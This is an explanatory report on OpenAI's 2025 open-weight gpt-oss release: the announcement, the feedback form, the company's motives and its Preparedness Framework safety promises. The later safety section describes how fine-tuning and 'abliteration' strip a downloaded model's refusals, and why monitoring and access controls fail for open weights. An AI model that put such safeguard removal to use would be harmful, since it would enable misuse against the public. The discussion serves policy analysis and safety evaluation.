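# OpenAI's March 2025 Announcement of an Open-Weight Model and Its Feedback Form

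## What OpenAI announced and what it asked developers

On 31 March 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced on the social network X that the company would release a language model for anyone to download. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had not done this since GPT-2 in 2019. On the same day it put a form on its website asking people what they wanted from the new model. OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, together called gpt-oss.

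### Weights, openness and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. With a closed model, only the developer has the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's apps and websites. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* gives ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, though the training data and training code usually aren't included.

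Press coverage of the announcement often called the coming model "open source", a stronger term than "open-weight". Singh (2025), in *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*, reserved it for models whose makers also release the source code, training data and methods. Under the test set by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of the term, people must be able to use the model for any purpose, modify it, study how it reaches its output, and share it, as Crouse (2025) summarised in *Developers Wanted*. Publishing only the weights makes a model hard to study, because outsiders do not know what went into its training.

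A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. This takes more time and computing power but tends to make the answers more accurate. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change its behaviour or abilities. A hospital might fine-tune an open-weight model on its own records, and someone else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI cannot recall a copy once somebody has downloaded it.

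The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing whether models have abilities that could cause severe harm and deciding whether to release those models. Before OpenAI releases a model that crosses the policy's "High capability" threshold, the model must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm.

### Altman's two posts

Altman began by saying that OpenAI would release a "powerful" new open-weight model with reasoning "in the coming months" and wanted to talk to developers about how to make it as useful as it could be. He cited no benchmark to support "powerful" and gave no size, licence or date. Reporters made their own comparisons to reasoning models that OpenAI already sold. Crouse likened the new model to o1, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025) likened it to o3-mini.

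He called it the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. OpenAI had openly released other kinds of models since then: Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had been thinking about releasing an open-weight model for a long time "but other priorities took precedence", and that "now it feels important to do". He did not say what those priorities were or what had changed, though in January, after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success with open models, he had admitted that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about open releases.

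He said OpenAI still had some decisions to make, so it would hold events for developers to "gather feedback and later play with early prototypes". The first would be in San Francisco within a few weeks, followed by sessions in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. He also looked forward to seeing how large companies and governments would use the model where they preferred to run one themselves.

On safety, Altman promised that OpenAI would evaluate the model under its preparedness framework before release, as it would any other model, and would "do extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release". He did not say what the extra work would be.

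In a second post the same day, about the licence, Altman wrote that OpenAI would not "do anything silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly active users from its open model. He was criticizing Meta, the owner of Facebook, whose Llama models were then the best-known open-weight family in the West. Meta lets most people use Llama freely but excludes services above that limit. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, explained the clause as a way to keep companies like OpenAI from building on Meta's work. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI was close to the limit. Very few other companies were, so the clause annoyed ordinary developers more than it restricted them.

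Altman's post ruled out only one licence clause, but The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to release open-weight reasoning LLM without usage restrictions* read it as promising a licence with no restrictive terms. The article more soundly inferred from his use of "open-weight" that OpenAI would probably publish the weights but withhold the other materials needed to fully reconstruct the model.

### The feedback form

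The form, on OpenAI's *Open model feedback* page, was short. OpenAI invited "developers, researchers, and the broader community" to fill it in, and gave as its aim to make the model "as useful as possible". It asked respondents for their location and some details about themselves. According to Crouse, it also asked for:

- links to their GitHub profile (GitHub is a site where programmers publish code) and to their social or professional profiles;
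- the open models they had used before;
- what they would want to see in an open-weight model from OpenAI;
- what they would use it for.

Crouse described the form as an application for the feedback sessions, which would explain why OpenAI asked where people lived and what they had built. It also means the questions were much better suited to programmers than to the "broader community".

Neither Crouse nor SiliconANGLE reports a question about safety, such as one on misuse, abilities OpenAI should withhold, or the safeguards a downloadable model needs. Both gave summaries, so they may have left out a question, and respondents could have raised safety under "wishes" anyway. Still, the form's stated aim was to learn how to make the model useful. OpenAI addressed safety in public statements instead, through Altman's two sentences and a post that day by Johannes Heidecke, a member of its staff.

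Some developers made fun of the form. In *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, acknowledged the mockery but thought OpenAI was trying to find out which uses were badly served by its API, the paid interface through which other companies' software calls models on OpenAI's computers. He called the form a very good sign for people who work with open models.

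In August 2026, a year after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the page's opening line still described the company as "planning to release our first open language model since GPT‑2".

### What developers asked for and what they got

Before the announcement, Altman had already asked for opinions in a poll on X on 18 February 2025 about OpenAI's "next open source project". Voters could choose between a model at the level of o3-mini, which would be "pretty small" but still need GPUs (the specialised processors that run most AI models), and the best model OpenAI could make for a phone. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* reported that the o3-mini option was ahead with a little over twelve hours to go. The voters were followers of Altman who chose to take part, and he had set both options.

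The fullest account of what developers wanted in the spring comes from OpenAI itself. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said that developers, businesses and governments had asked for an open model. He listed their needs in the part of his statement that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reposted on 1 April. They wanted fine-tuning for specialised tasks, more control over latency (the wait for an answer), and the ability to run a model on their own premises with full control of their data. Lightcap was describing earlier conversations with startups and developers. His list cannot be a summary of responses to the form, which had been up for about a day.

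Lambert also advised OpenAI to choose a permissive licence, make sure the common tools for running open models worked properly with the release, and be careful about calling it "open source", since people who distinguish open-source from open-weight models have a point.

The release of 5 August seems to respond to these requests. The right-hand column draws on OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) and *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that came with the models.

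| Request | Voiced by | What OpenAI shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for specialised tasks | Lightcap, for developers and customers | Weights that anyone can download and alter |
| Control over latency | Lightcap, likewise | Three levels of reasoning effort |
| Use on one's own premises | Lightcap, likewise | Models that need 80 GB or 16 GB of memory |
| A permissive licence | Lambert | Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy |
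| Support in common tools | Lambert | vLLM, llama.cpp, Ollama and others at launch |
| Care with the term "open source" | Lambert | "Open-weight" in the documents, "oss" in the name |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets people use, change and redistribute a work, including commercially. It has no cap on the number of users, so Altman kept his word on that point. The last row was at best partly met, because programmers ordinarily read "oss" as "open-source software", and OpenAI did not release the training data. The model card describes the data only briefly, as trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

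Developers set the reasoning effort by writing "Reasoning: low", "medium" or "high" in the system prompt, the standing instructions they give a model. At the higher settings, the model writes longer chains of intermediate steps. On the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, gpt-oss-120b without tools got 50.4% right at the low setting, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. A developer who needs quick replies to easy questions can choose the low setting if weaker mathematics is acceptable.

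The larger model has 116.8 billion weights and the smaller one 20.9 billion. Both are "mixtures of experts", in which each layer contains many small subnetworks (128 in the larger model, 32 in the smaller) and a router picks four of them for each token. The larger model therefore uses only about 5.1 billion of its weights per token, which keeps it fast, but all of its weights must be held in memory. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision, they would take up roughly 234 GB. OpenAI stored more than nine-tenths of them at 4.25 bits each, which reduced the file to 60.8 GiB, small enough for a single 80 GB data-centre GPU. The smaller model runs in 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have but most phones don't.

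According to OpenAI's own measurements, the smaller model performs about as well as o3-mini on common benchmarks, so OpenAI built the option that was leading in February. The larger model comes close to o4-mini, a newer model that OpenAI was selling at the time.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the responses to the form, or any account of what developers told it at the events. The launch post contains no count or summary of the responses. The model card's only mention of this feedback is the phrase "Developed with feedback from the open-source community", and it gives no example of a decision that the feedback changed. OpenAI was more specific about its early partners. It named AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake, and said it had worked with them on uses such as hosting the models on their own premises and fine-tuning them on specialised data.

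The match in the table is weak evidence that the feedback shaped the models, because several of the choices came before the feedback. On the day the form went up, Altman promised a reasoning model and ruled out a user limit like Meta's. OpenAI's paid reasoning models already had the three effort levels. Lambert, who had seen none of the responses, predicted a reasoning model under an MIT or Apache licence (MIT is another permissive one). He based this on OpenAI's commercial interests, reasoning that it would want people to adopt the model and that a plain licence would undercut Google and Meta.

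He had forecast a model with about 30 billion weights, partly because he thought OpenAI would avoid competing with its own paid models, but OpenAI released one model somewhat smaller than that and one almost four times that size. If developers changed anything of substance, they more likely influenced the decision to offer two sizes than the licence or the reasoning. Altman's February poll had asked people to choose between a model for GPUs and one for small devices, and by August OpenAI had built one for a data-centre GPU and one for a laptop. Only OpenAI knows whether the form or the events influenced that decision.

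## Why OpenAI returned to open weights

OpenAI had not released the weights of its language models for more than five years before Altman's post. The company cited its customers and its mission as reasons for the change, while outside analysts gave more importance to competition. A lawsuit in 2026 revealed an old email in which Altman had given his board a more aggressive reason for open releases.

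### How OpenAI's language models became closed

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would share its research. On 2 January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He was considering a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow suddenly and very fast. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI later released the email to defend itself against Musk, who was suing it for abandoning its mission, and Willison (2024) quoted the passage.

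Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term, "for recruitment purposes". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded from this that OpenAI's openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. That is a fair reading of Sutskever, but he was one of several founders.

OpenAI first publicly departed from open releases in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released the model in stages while it watched for misuse, starting with 124 million weights and moving up to 355 million in May and 774 million in August. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and released the full version, with 1.5 billion weights.

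In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, only through its API. OpenAI said the income would pay for research and few outsiders could afford to run such a large model. It also said it could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not take back published weights. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size, citing both competition and safety.

Later, according to Goldman, OpenAI said that it could not release open models partly because Chinese firms would use them to improve their own. As late as January 2025, the company stressed working with the US government to "protect the most capable models" from adversaries and competitors.

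This applies only to language models, since OpenAI kept publishing other kinds. According to a summary of its August 2025 statement, *Open Weights and AI for All* (2025), the company presented gpt-oss as part of a history that also included GPT-2, Whisper and CLIP. That history is real, but it leaves out every language model from GPT-3 onwards, from which OpenAI made most of its money.

### Customers and mission

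In a statement that Willison reposted, Lightcap explained the decision in commercial terms. He argued that as models improve, people want "to run them everywhere", including in places OpenAI's own computers cannot serve.

Naveen Rao, vice president of AI at the data company Databricks, told Goldman that a financial firm might not want customer data to leave its own systems, and a manufacturer might want AI inside factory hardware with no internet connection. OpenAI could not sell either of them a model that ran only in the cloud. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Goldman that an open model could also help OpenAI sell its paid ones. A customer's project might run partly in the cloud and partly on a laptop or a robot, and without an open model OpenAI would have to use another company's model for the part outside the cloud. Google already covered both with its closed Gemini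 models and its smaller open Gemma models.

If they are right, OpenAI gave up little by releasing an open model. Many of the people who downloaded it would not have become API customers, and some of the rest would buy more from OpenAI because of it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar point at the August launch, when he called open models "complementary" to the company's other products.

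Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave a political reason for the move on the day it was announced. He wrote on LinkedIn that for American-led "democratic AI" to prevail over AI led by the Chinese Communist Party, "we need to strike a balance between open and closed models". He argued that open models would give developers around the world powerful tools and spread democratic principles, while closed models would preserve safeguards against misuse and protect America's advantage. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman returned to the theme in August, saying he wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values".

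Rao thought OpenAI was "talking out of both sides" by calling open models dangerous while trying to benefit from the people who build on them. OpenAI can consistently hold both positions if it publishes weaker models and keeps its best ones closed, as it did in August, when it released GPT-5, a closed model, two days after gpt-oss. But Lehane didn't say how OpenAI would decide which models to release. He also used rivalry with China as a reason to release weights, when OpenAI had recently used it as a reason to withhold them. Only a change in the facts about Chinese models can explain this reversal. If Chinese companies were going to give away strong models whatever OpenAI did, withholding its own weights protected less, and developers abroad would build on Chinese models by default.

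### DeepSeek and Meta

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many benchmarks, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the weights under the permissive MIT licence. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI needed as much hardware as they had assumed. Goldman noted indications that DeepSeek used outputs from o1 to start R1's training in reasoning. If so, keeping o1 closed had not kept OpenAI's technology from a Chinese rival.

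On 31 January Altman and other OpenAI leaders took questions on Reddit, where somebody asked whether the company would consider releasing weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it. He said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) presented the remark as a response to the "DeepSeek shock".

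Press accounts often omit the qualifications Altman attached to his remark that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"* (Sherrer, 2025) reports his admission that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view. He also said that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority then. So eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI had not yet decided to follow its example. Eighteen days later Altman was polling his followers on which open model to build, and by the end of March he had promised one.

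Altman conceded in the same session that OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years. A company gains most from secrecy when nobody else can do what it does. Once others give away models nearly as good as its best, it can still charge for its best model, but it gains less from keeping the models just below that secret.

Rao doubted that DeepSeek was the main cause. He told Goldman that R1 showed Chinese start-ups were no longer behind, but that many people in the field already knew this. He thought OpenAI was responding to a slower change, in which value was moving from models to the systems companies build around them. He said OpenAI would "lose a lot of influence, goodwill, and community innovation" if it ignored the open-source community. Rao had a commercial reason to see the market this way, because Databricks sells tools for building such systems, but Curran had no such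 reason and described a similar shift.

Rao also argued that OpenAI would have to take on Meta, which had become "the standard-bearer for open-source AI, at least in the West", to win influence among developers. Altman's jibe at the Llama licence fits this, as does the date of his post, a few weeks before Meta was due to release Llama 4. Developers write tools and guides for the family of models they build on, which makes it more attractive to other developers. OpenAI had that advantage among users of paid APIs but had no language model newer than GPT-2 to offer people who wanted to run their own.

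### Altman's 2022 email to the board

On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about its open-source strategy. He proposed building a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and releasing it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had released the image generator Stable Diffusion that August, and people had adopted it very quickly. Altman wrote that such a release generally "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models", and that new projects would have more trouble raising money because of it. Willison (2026) published the passage in July 2026 and traced it to the evidence in Musk v. Altman, Musk's suit against the company.

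A lab that releases a model attracts less attention and fewer users if OpenAI already gives away one as good. Investors also have less reason to back a start-up whose main product people can get from OpenAI for free. OpenAI could give such a model away because it would still be selling something better.

*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a similar exchange from that year, also from the lawsuit, in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, replied that the company was missing a chance to set standards for a growing group of developers. She wanted to bring the technology to as many people as possible, and listed "reducing competition" among the long-term benefits. But she objected to rushing out a model in a couple of weeks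 because Stability was about to release one, which was "not in line at all with my motivations". OpenAI's leaders evidently had several motives at once, most of which appear in Murati's message.

Altman wrote publicly in March 2025 that OpenAI had been thinking about an open-weight model for a long time. The email also supports this, since he was already proposing one in 2022. In 2025, he left out the reason he had given the board.

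The email is weak evidence of why OpenAI released gpt-oss. Altman wrote it two and a half years before the announcement, about a much weaker model, and OpenAI did not carry out the plan. By 2025 an open model could also do far less to discourage competitors, because Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral had all published capable models, and the first three did not depend on outside investors to fund the next one. A free model from OpenAI could still make it harder for a new start-up to compete, but it would no longer be the first. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), but his complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so the jurors did not have to decide why it wanted to publish models.

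### OpenAI's open-weight models since gpt-oss

If OpenAI had permanently changed its strategy, it would probably keep releasing open models. It has released at least two since August 2025, both for narrow purposes.

The first came on 29 October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a pair of models that reason about whether content breaks a safety policy written by the developer, such as rules for forum posts. OpenAI made the pair by fine-tuning the two gpt-oss models, so neither is a new general model. By April 2026 it had also released Privacy Filter, which runs on a user's own machine to find and remove personal information in text, according to LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026). Both releases carry the Apache 2.0 licence.

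OpenAI does not seem to have released a general successor to gpt-oss. In spring 2026 a user of its developer forum was still asking for one in a thread called *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. The user wanted a model with 48 billion weights, trained on the outputs of GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's closed models. Between 9 July and 4 November 2026 OpenAI listed nine releases on its research page, including GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6, and presented none as open-weight. The list may be incomplete, but OpenAI is unlikely to have left a major open model off it.

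Meanwhile, the reasons for releasing an open-weight model had grown stronger. In a 2026 developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Mozilla also reported usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers are the sort of developers OpenAI said it wanted to reach, though they are not typical of all AI users.

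Some people at OpenAI had also become publicly wary of open weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that reportedly performed about as well as the best American ones. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as its head of strategic futures, responded with a long post on X. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Ball called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and said that they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on things like data centres and chips. But he added that he might accept open weights for a model with K3's level of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what available models already make possible. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

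Ball's point about spending is close to what Altman told the board in 2022, that a good free model makes it harder for other companies to raise money. Altman saw this as an advantage if OpenAI gave the model away. By 2026 Chinese companies were giving models away, and OpenAI was among the companies that could lose from it. Ball was writing in a personal capacity and had joined OpenAI too recently to know its motives in 2025. Still, his description of the company does not fit what Altman meant by being on the right side of history.

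### Which explanation fits best

The table sets out what one would expect to see under each explanation if it were the main one.

| | Customers and mission | Competition | Holding back rivals | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gradual, with no obvious date | Soon after a rival's success | Before rivals publish similar models | Announcement ten weeks after R1 |
| Size | Fits customers' own machines | Strong enough to win developers from R1 and Llama | Matches what rivals are about to publish | One for a data-centre GPU, one for a laptop |
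| Licence | Permissive | Permissive | Permissive | Apache 2.0 |
| Later releases | Regular updates | New models as rivals improve | New models as rivals improve | Two specialised releases, no known general successor |

The timing suggests that competition, particularly from DeepSeek, was the more likely reason. Banks and factories had wanted to run models on their own premises for years, and Lightcap named no event that made this urgent in early 2025. R1 did make open weights urgent, and in Altman's statements they rose from a low priority to a public promise within two months of the Reddit session. Rao may be right that the market had been moving this way for longer, and that may have made the decision sensible. But R1 seems to have prompted OpenAI to act, by which time it was much too late to pre-empt any competitor.

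The models' sizes fit Lightcap's account better. R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for a laptop or a single GPU, and a company that mainly wanted to beat it might have built something comparable. OpenAI built models for the machines that customers have. Goldman reported that OpenAI also chose not to compare them with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models at launch, and told journalists that others could run those tests. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep the models modest in size. Rao, like Lambert, expected it to avoid undercutting what it sold, and he predicted a model that was "big—but not too big". The laptop version may also have had another purpose, since Altman had proposed a model for consumer hardware in 2022 to discourage others.

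The licence fits each of the explanations. Customers prefer simple terms, a company competing with Meta and DeepSeek has to be at least as generous as they are, and a free model discourages rivals most when it spreads widely. Altman's 2022 plan for discouraging rivals did not require barring them from using the model, because it relied on making similar models less worth releasing.

None of the explanations accounts well for the lack of a successor to gpt-oss within the year. Demand for open models continued and Chinese competition grew stronger, and either should have led to one. OpenAI was most likely responding to its embarrassment in early 2025, when a Chinese start-up was giving away a reasoning model and OpenAI had no modern open model. Having gpt-oss removed that embarrassment, even after other models overtook it, so OpenAI could return to the "other priorities" that Altman had blamed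 for the long delay. This is an inference from what OpenAI did, and a new open model would be evidence against it.

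## The safety promise and the dispute over it

On 31 March 2025, Altman made two separate safety promises about the open model. He said OpenAI would evaluate it "like we would for any other model", which ruled out an exemption from the usual tests. He also promised extra work, conceding that the usual tests might not be enough for a model that outsiders could modify, but he did not explain how anyone would know whether OpenAI had done that work.

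Johannes Heidecke was more specific in his post the same day, which Tom's Guide reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI "will not release models we believe pose catastrophic risks". The company was paying particular attention to "adversarial fine-tuning", which is further training by someone who wants the model to do harm. It would also test the model before release, internally and "with trusted third-party experts".

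Outsiders could later check whether OpenAI had fine-tuned the model as an attacker would and whether anyone outside the company had helped test it. The pledge about catastrophic risks is harder to enforce because it depends on what OpenAI believes.

### The rules in March and the rules in August

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI was still working under the first version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under this framework, OpenAI rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas, once before safeguards and once after. OpenAI could release only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards.

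The beta has no rule on releasing weights and treats them only as something to protect from theft. Anyone who has a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, so the relevant rating for an open-weight model is the one given before safeguards are applied, but the beta makes release depend on the rating given afterward.

Fifteen days after Altman's post, OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company first used version 2 for the launch of o3 and o4-mini that month, and that version also applied to gpt-oss in August.

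| | Beta, in force on 31 March | Version 2, from 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fine-tuned versions | For every model, tailored to each kind of misuse | An example of what to do "if the weights will be released" |
| Weights | Something to protect from theft | Also something OpenAI might release, which can require a new assessment |
| Areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
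| Condition for release | Medium risk or lower after safeguards | Below High, or safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm |

The first row complicates Altman's promises. Under the beta, OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of all its models, so doing this for the open one was part of treating it "like any other model". Under version 2, OpenAI would fine-tune models for testing mainly when it planned to release their weights. This testing could then count as the extra work, although OpenAI had promised in 2023 to do it for every model.

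OpenAI also stopped testing for persuasion. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would handle that risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The last two work best when OpenAI can see how people use a model, which it can't do with a downloaded copy. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared mass-produced fake news, but its tests for its next open language model, gpt-oss, didn't cover that kind of risk. By 2025, though, people could use many other open models to write propaganda, so gpt-oss probably added little to the risk.

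In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", someone with only basic relevant training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model could be useful for ordinary fraud and still be far below High. OpenAI relies on other safeguards for lesser harms, but many of those also depend on OpenAI running the model itself.

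### What OpenAI told the government in 2024

OpenAI had already said publicly how developers should test open-weight models. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on these models. OpenAI (2024) replied on 27 March that tests should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. OpenAI quoted this passage in the gpt-oss model card as one of its "longstanding views".

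The view was sixteen months old by then. It came well before DeepSeek's R1 and a year before Altman's post, so OpenAI did not invent the standard to suit gpt-oss. But the view was given as advice to a regulator, and it let OpenAI decide which modifications were "reasonable" to test.

The comment also discussed how to handle a dangerous open model. OpenAI wrote that developers might be unable to rely on safeguards around the model, such as filters and monitoring, because a malicious user with the weights could often remove them. It thought this mattered little in 2024, since even its best models were not especially risky. If a future model did pose severe risks, the way to make an open release safer might be to prepare the rest of the world for it. OpenAI suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to such models so they could improve their defences, and screening orders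 for synthetic DNA more carefully. Most of that work would fall to governments and other companies.

### Why the usual safeguards fail

In version 2, OpenAI listed three kinds of protection against malicious users that could justify releasing a High model. All of them weaken or disappear once anyone can download the weights.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. Someone with the weights can instead fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, or use "abliteration", which removes the internal pattern behind refusals. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, abliteration takes little expertise or money, and people have published hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but *On Evaluating the Durability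 of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions against relying on them too much in their current state.

Filtering a model's training data, which OpenAI lists under the same heading, should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because removing refusals won't reveal a dangerous fact the model never learned. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the data for gpt-oss, though an attacker could try to train the knowledge back in or let the model search the web for it.

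When OpenAI runs a model itself, it can look for harmful requests, block them and ban the people who make them. In its NTIA comment, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It said this would have been impossible if it had published the models' weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

Under **trust-based access**, OpenAI can limit a powerful model to people it has vetted. Version 2 lists "releasing weights" among the forms of access OpenAI might vary by customer, so it could give the weights only to a trusted laboratory. A public download rules out such limits because OpenAI doesn't know who has a copy.

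OpenAI has almost no way to show that its safeguards are sufficient for a High model that anyone can download. Its only practical option is to show that an open-weight model stays below High even after a capable attacker has modified it. This follows from Version 2's requirements for a High model, although Version 2 does not state it as a rule, and it explains why adversarial fine-tuning mattered so much to the promise. OpenAI later concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High even after such training.

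This relies heavily on one round of tests. In version 2, OpenAI says it treats any such round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to get results out of a model. It therefore promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests as needed. If a reassessment revealed a problem, OpenAI could add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it, but it could only warn people about an open one.

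The same problem limits oversight within the company. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and can act without the group. Altman, who made the promise, therefore also had the authority to decide whether OpenAI had kept it. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision and the full board can reverse it, but for open weights a reversal is useful only before the release.

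### The marginal-risk clause

Version 2 contains one possible way around the usual requirements. If another company releases a High or more dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. The idea is that OpenAI's caution achieves less if people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

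- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The third condition would be hard to meet with an open-weight model. If the rival's model is also open, attackers can strip the safeguards from both. If the rival's model is closed, even a careless company can monitor its users and ban some of them, which OpenAI could not do with a model that people download. The clause is therefore much more useful for closed models.

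OpenAI did not invoke the clause for gpt-oss because it found the model to be below High. It separately assessed marginal risk by asking whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Version 2 does not require that comparison for a model below High, so the term "extra work" fits the comparison better than it fits the fine-tuning.

### The arguments over the promise

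OpenAI held that it could safely publish a model if even a determined attacker could not make it too dangerous, and that it should keep more dangerous models closed. In June 2025 Heidecke, whom Fortune (2025) identified as OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach High for biological risk, which would put them in the second category. The argument is sound if tests can detect what a modified model could do.

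The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, had disputed this in its answer to the NTIA. MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) argues that nobody can reliably rule out unexpected abilities in a model after training, or reverse the release of its weights. MIRI accepted that the systems of the time were probably not capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. Its objection is therefore weaker against gpt-oss, which was less capable than OpenAI's best closed models, than against the open models that might follow. Still, OpenAI concedes part of MIRI's point by describing its tests as a lower bound. The two organizations differ over how far below the threshold a model should be before a company takes an irreversible step.

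Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, objected to developers deciding on their own how to release their models. Their *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that developers had no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. In an article for Transformer, they cited gpt-oss as a release that rested solely on its developer's judgement. They want a rigorous risk assessment to determine how open a model should be, with several tiers between open and closed. Their criticism applies to Altman's promise even if OpenAI did everything he said, since OpenAI wrote the Framework, changed it two weeks after the promise and judged the results. Outside testers address this criticism only if they can see enough and publish what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access to open-weight models, because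 auditors can't assess the effects of modification just by sending prompts and reading the answers.

Many developers who use open models objected from the other side. martinald (2025) posted news of the July delay, *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model*, on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A user called Havoc replied that safety work on such models was "pointless security theatre", because people had long known how to remove safeguards. Another, etaioinshrdlu, pointed to existing uncensored versions of Llama. A third, ryao, suspected that "safety tests" were a marketing scheme and argued that nobody would die because a language model gave an answer its makers disliked.

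Havoc and etaioinshrdlu were right that people can remove the safeguards, as OpenAI had told the NTIA. Safety work is still useful, though. Refusals matter to a company that puts an unmodified model in front of its customers, and they stop people who don't bother to look for another version. If refusals are easy to remove, testing what the model can do without them also becomes more important. Only ryao's argument would make that testing unnecessary too, and it assumes that no model can give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. Heidecke's forecast suggests that OpenAI expected its own models to be able to give such help soon.

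### The delays of June and July 2025

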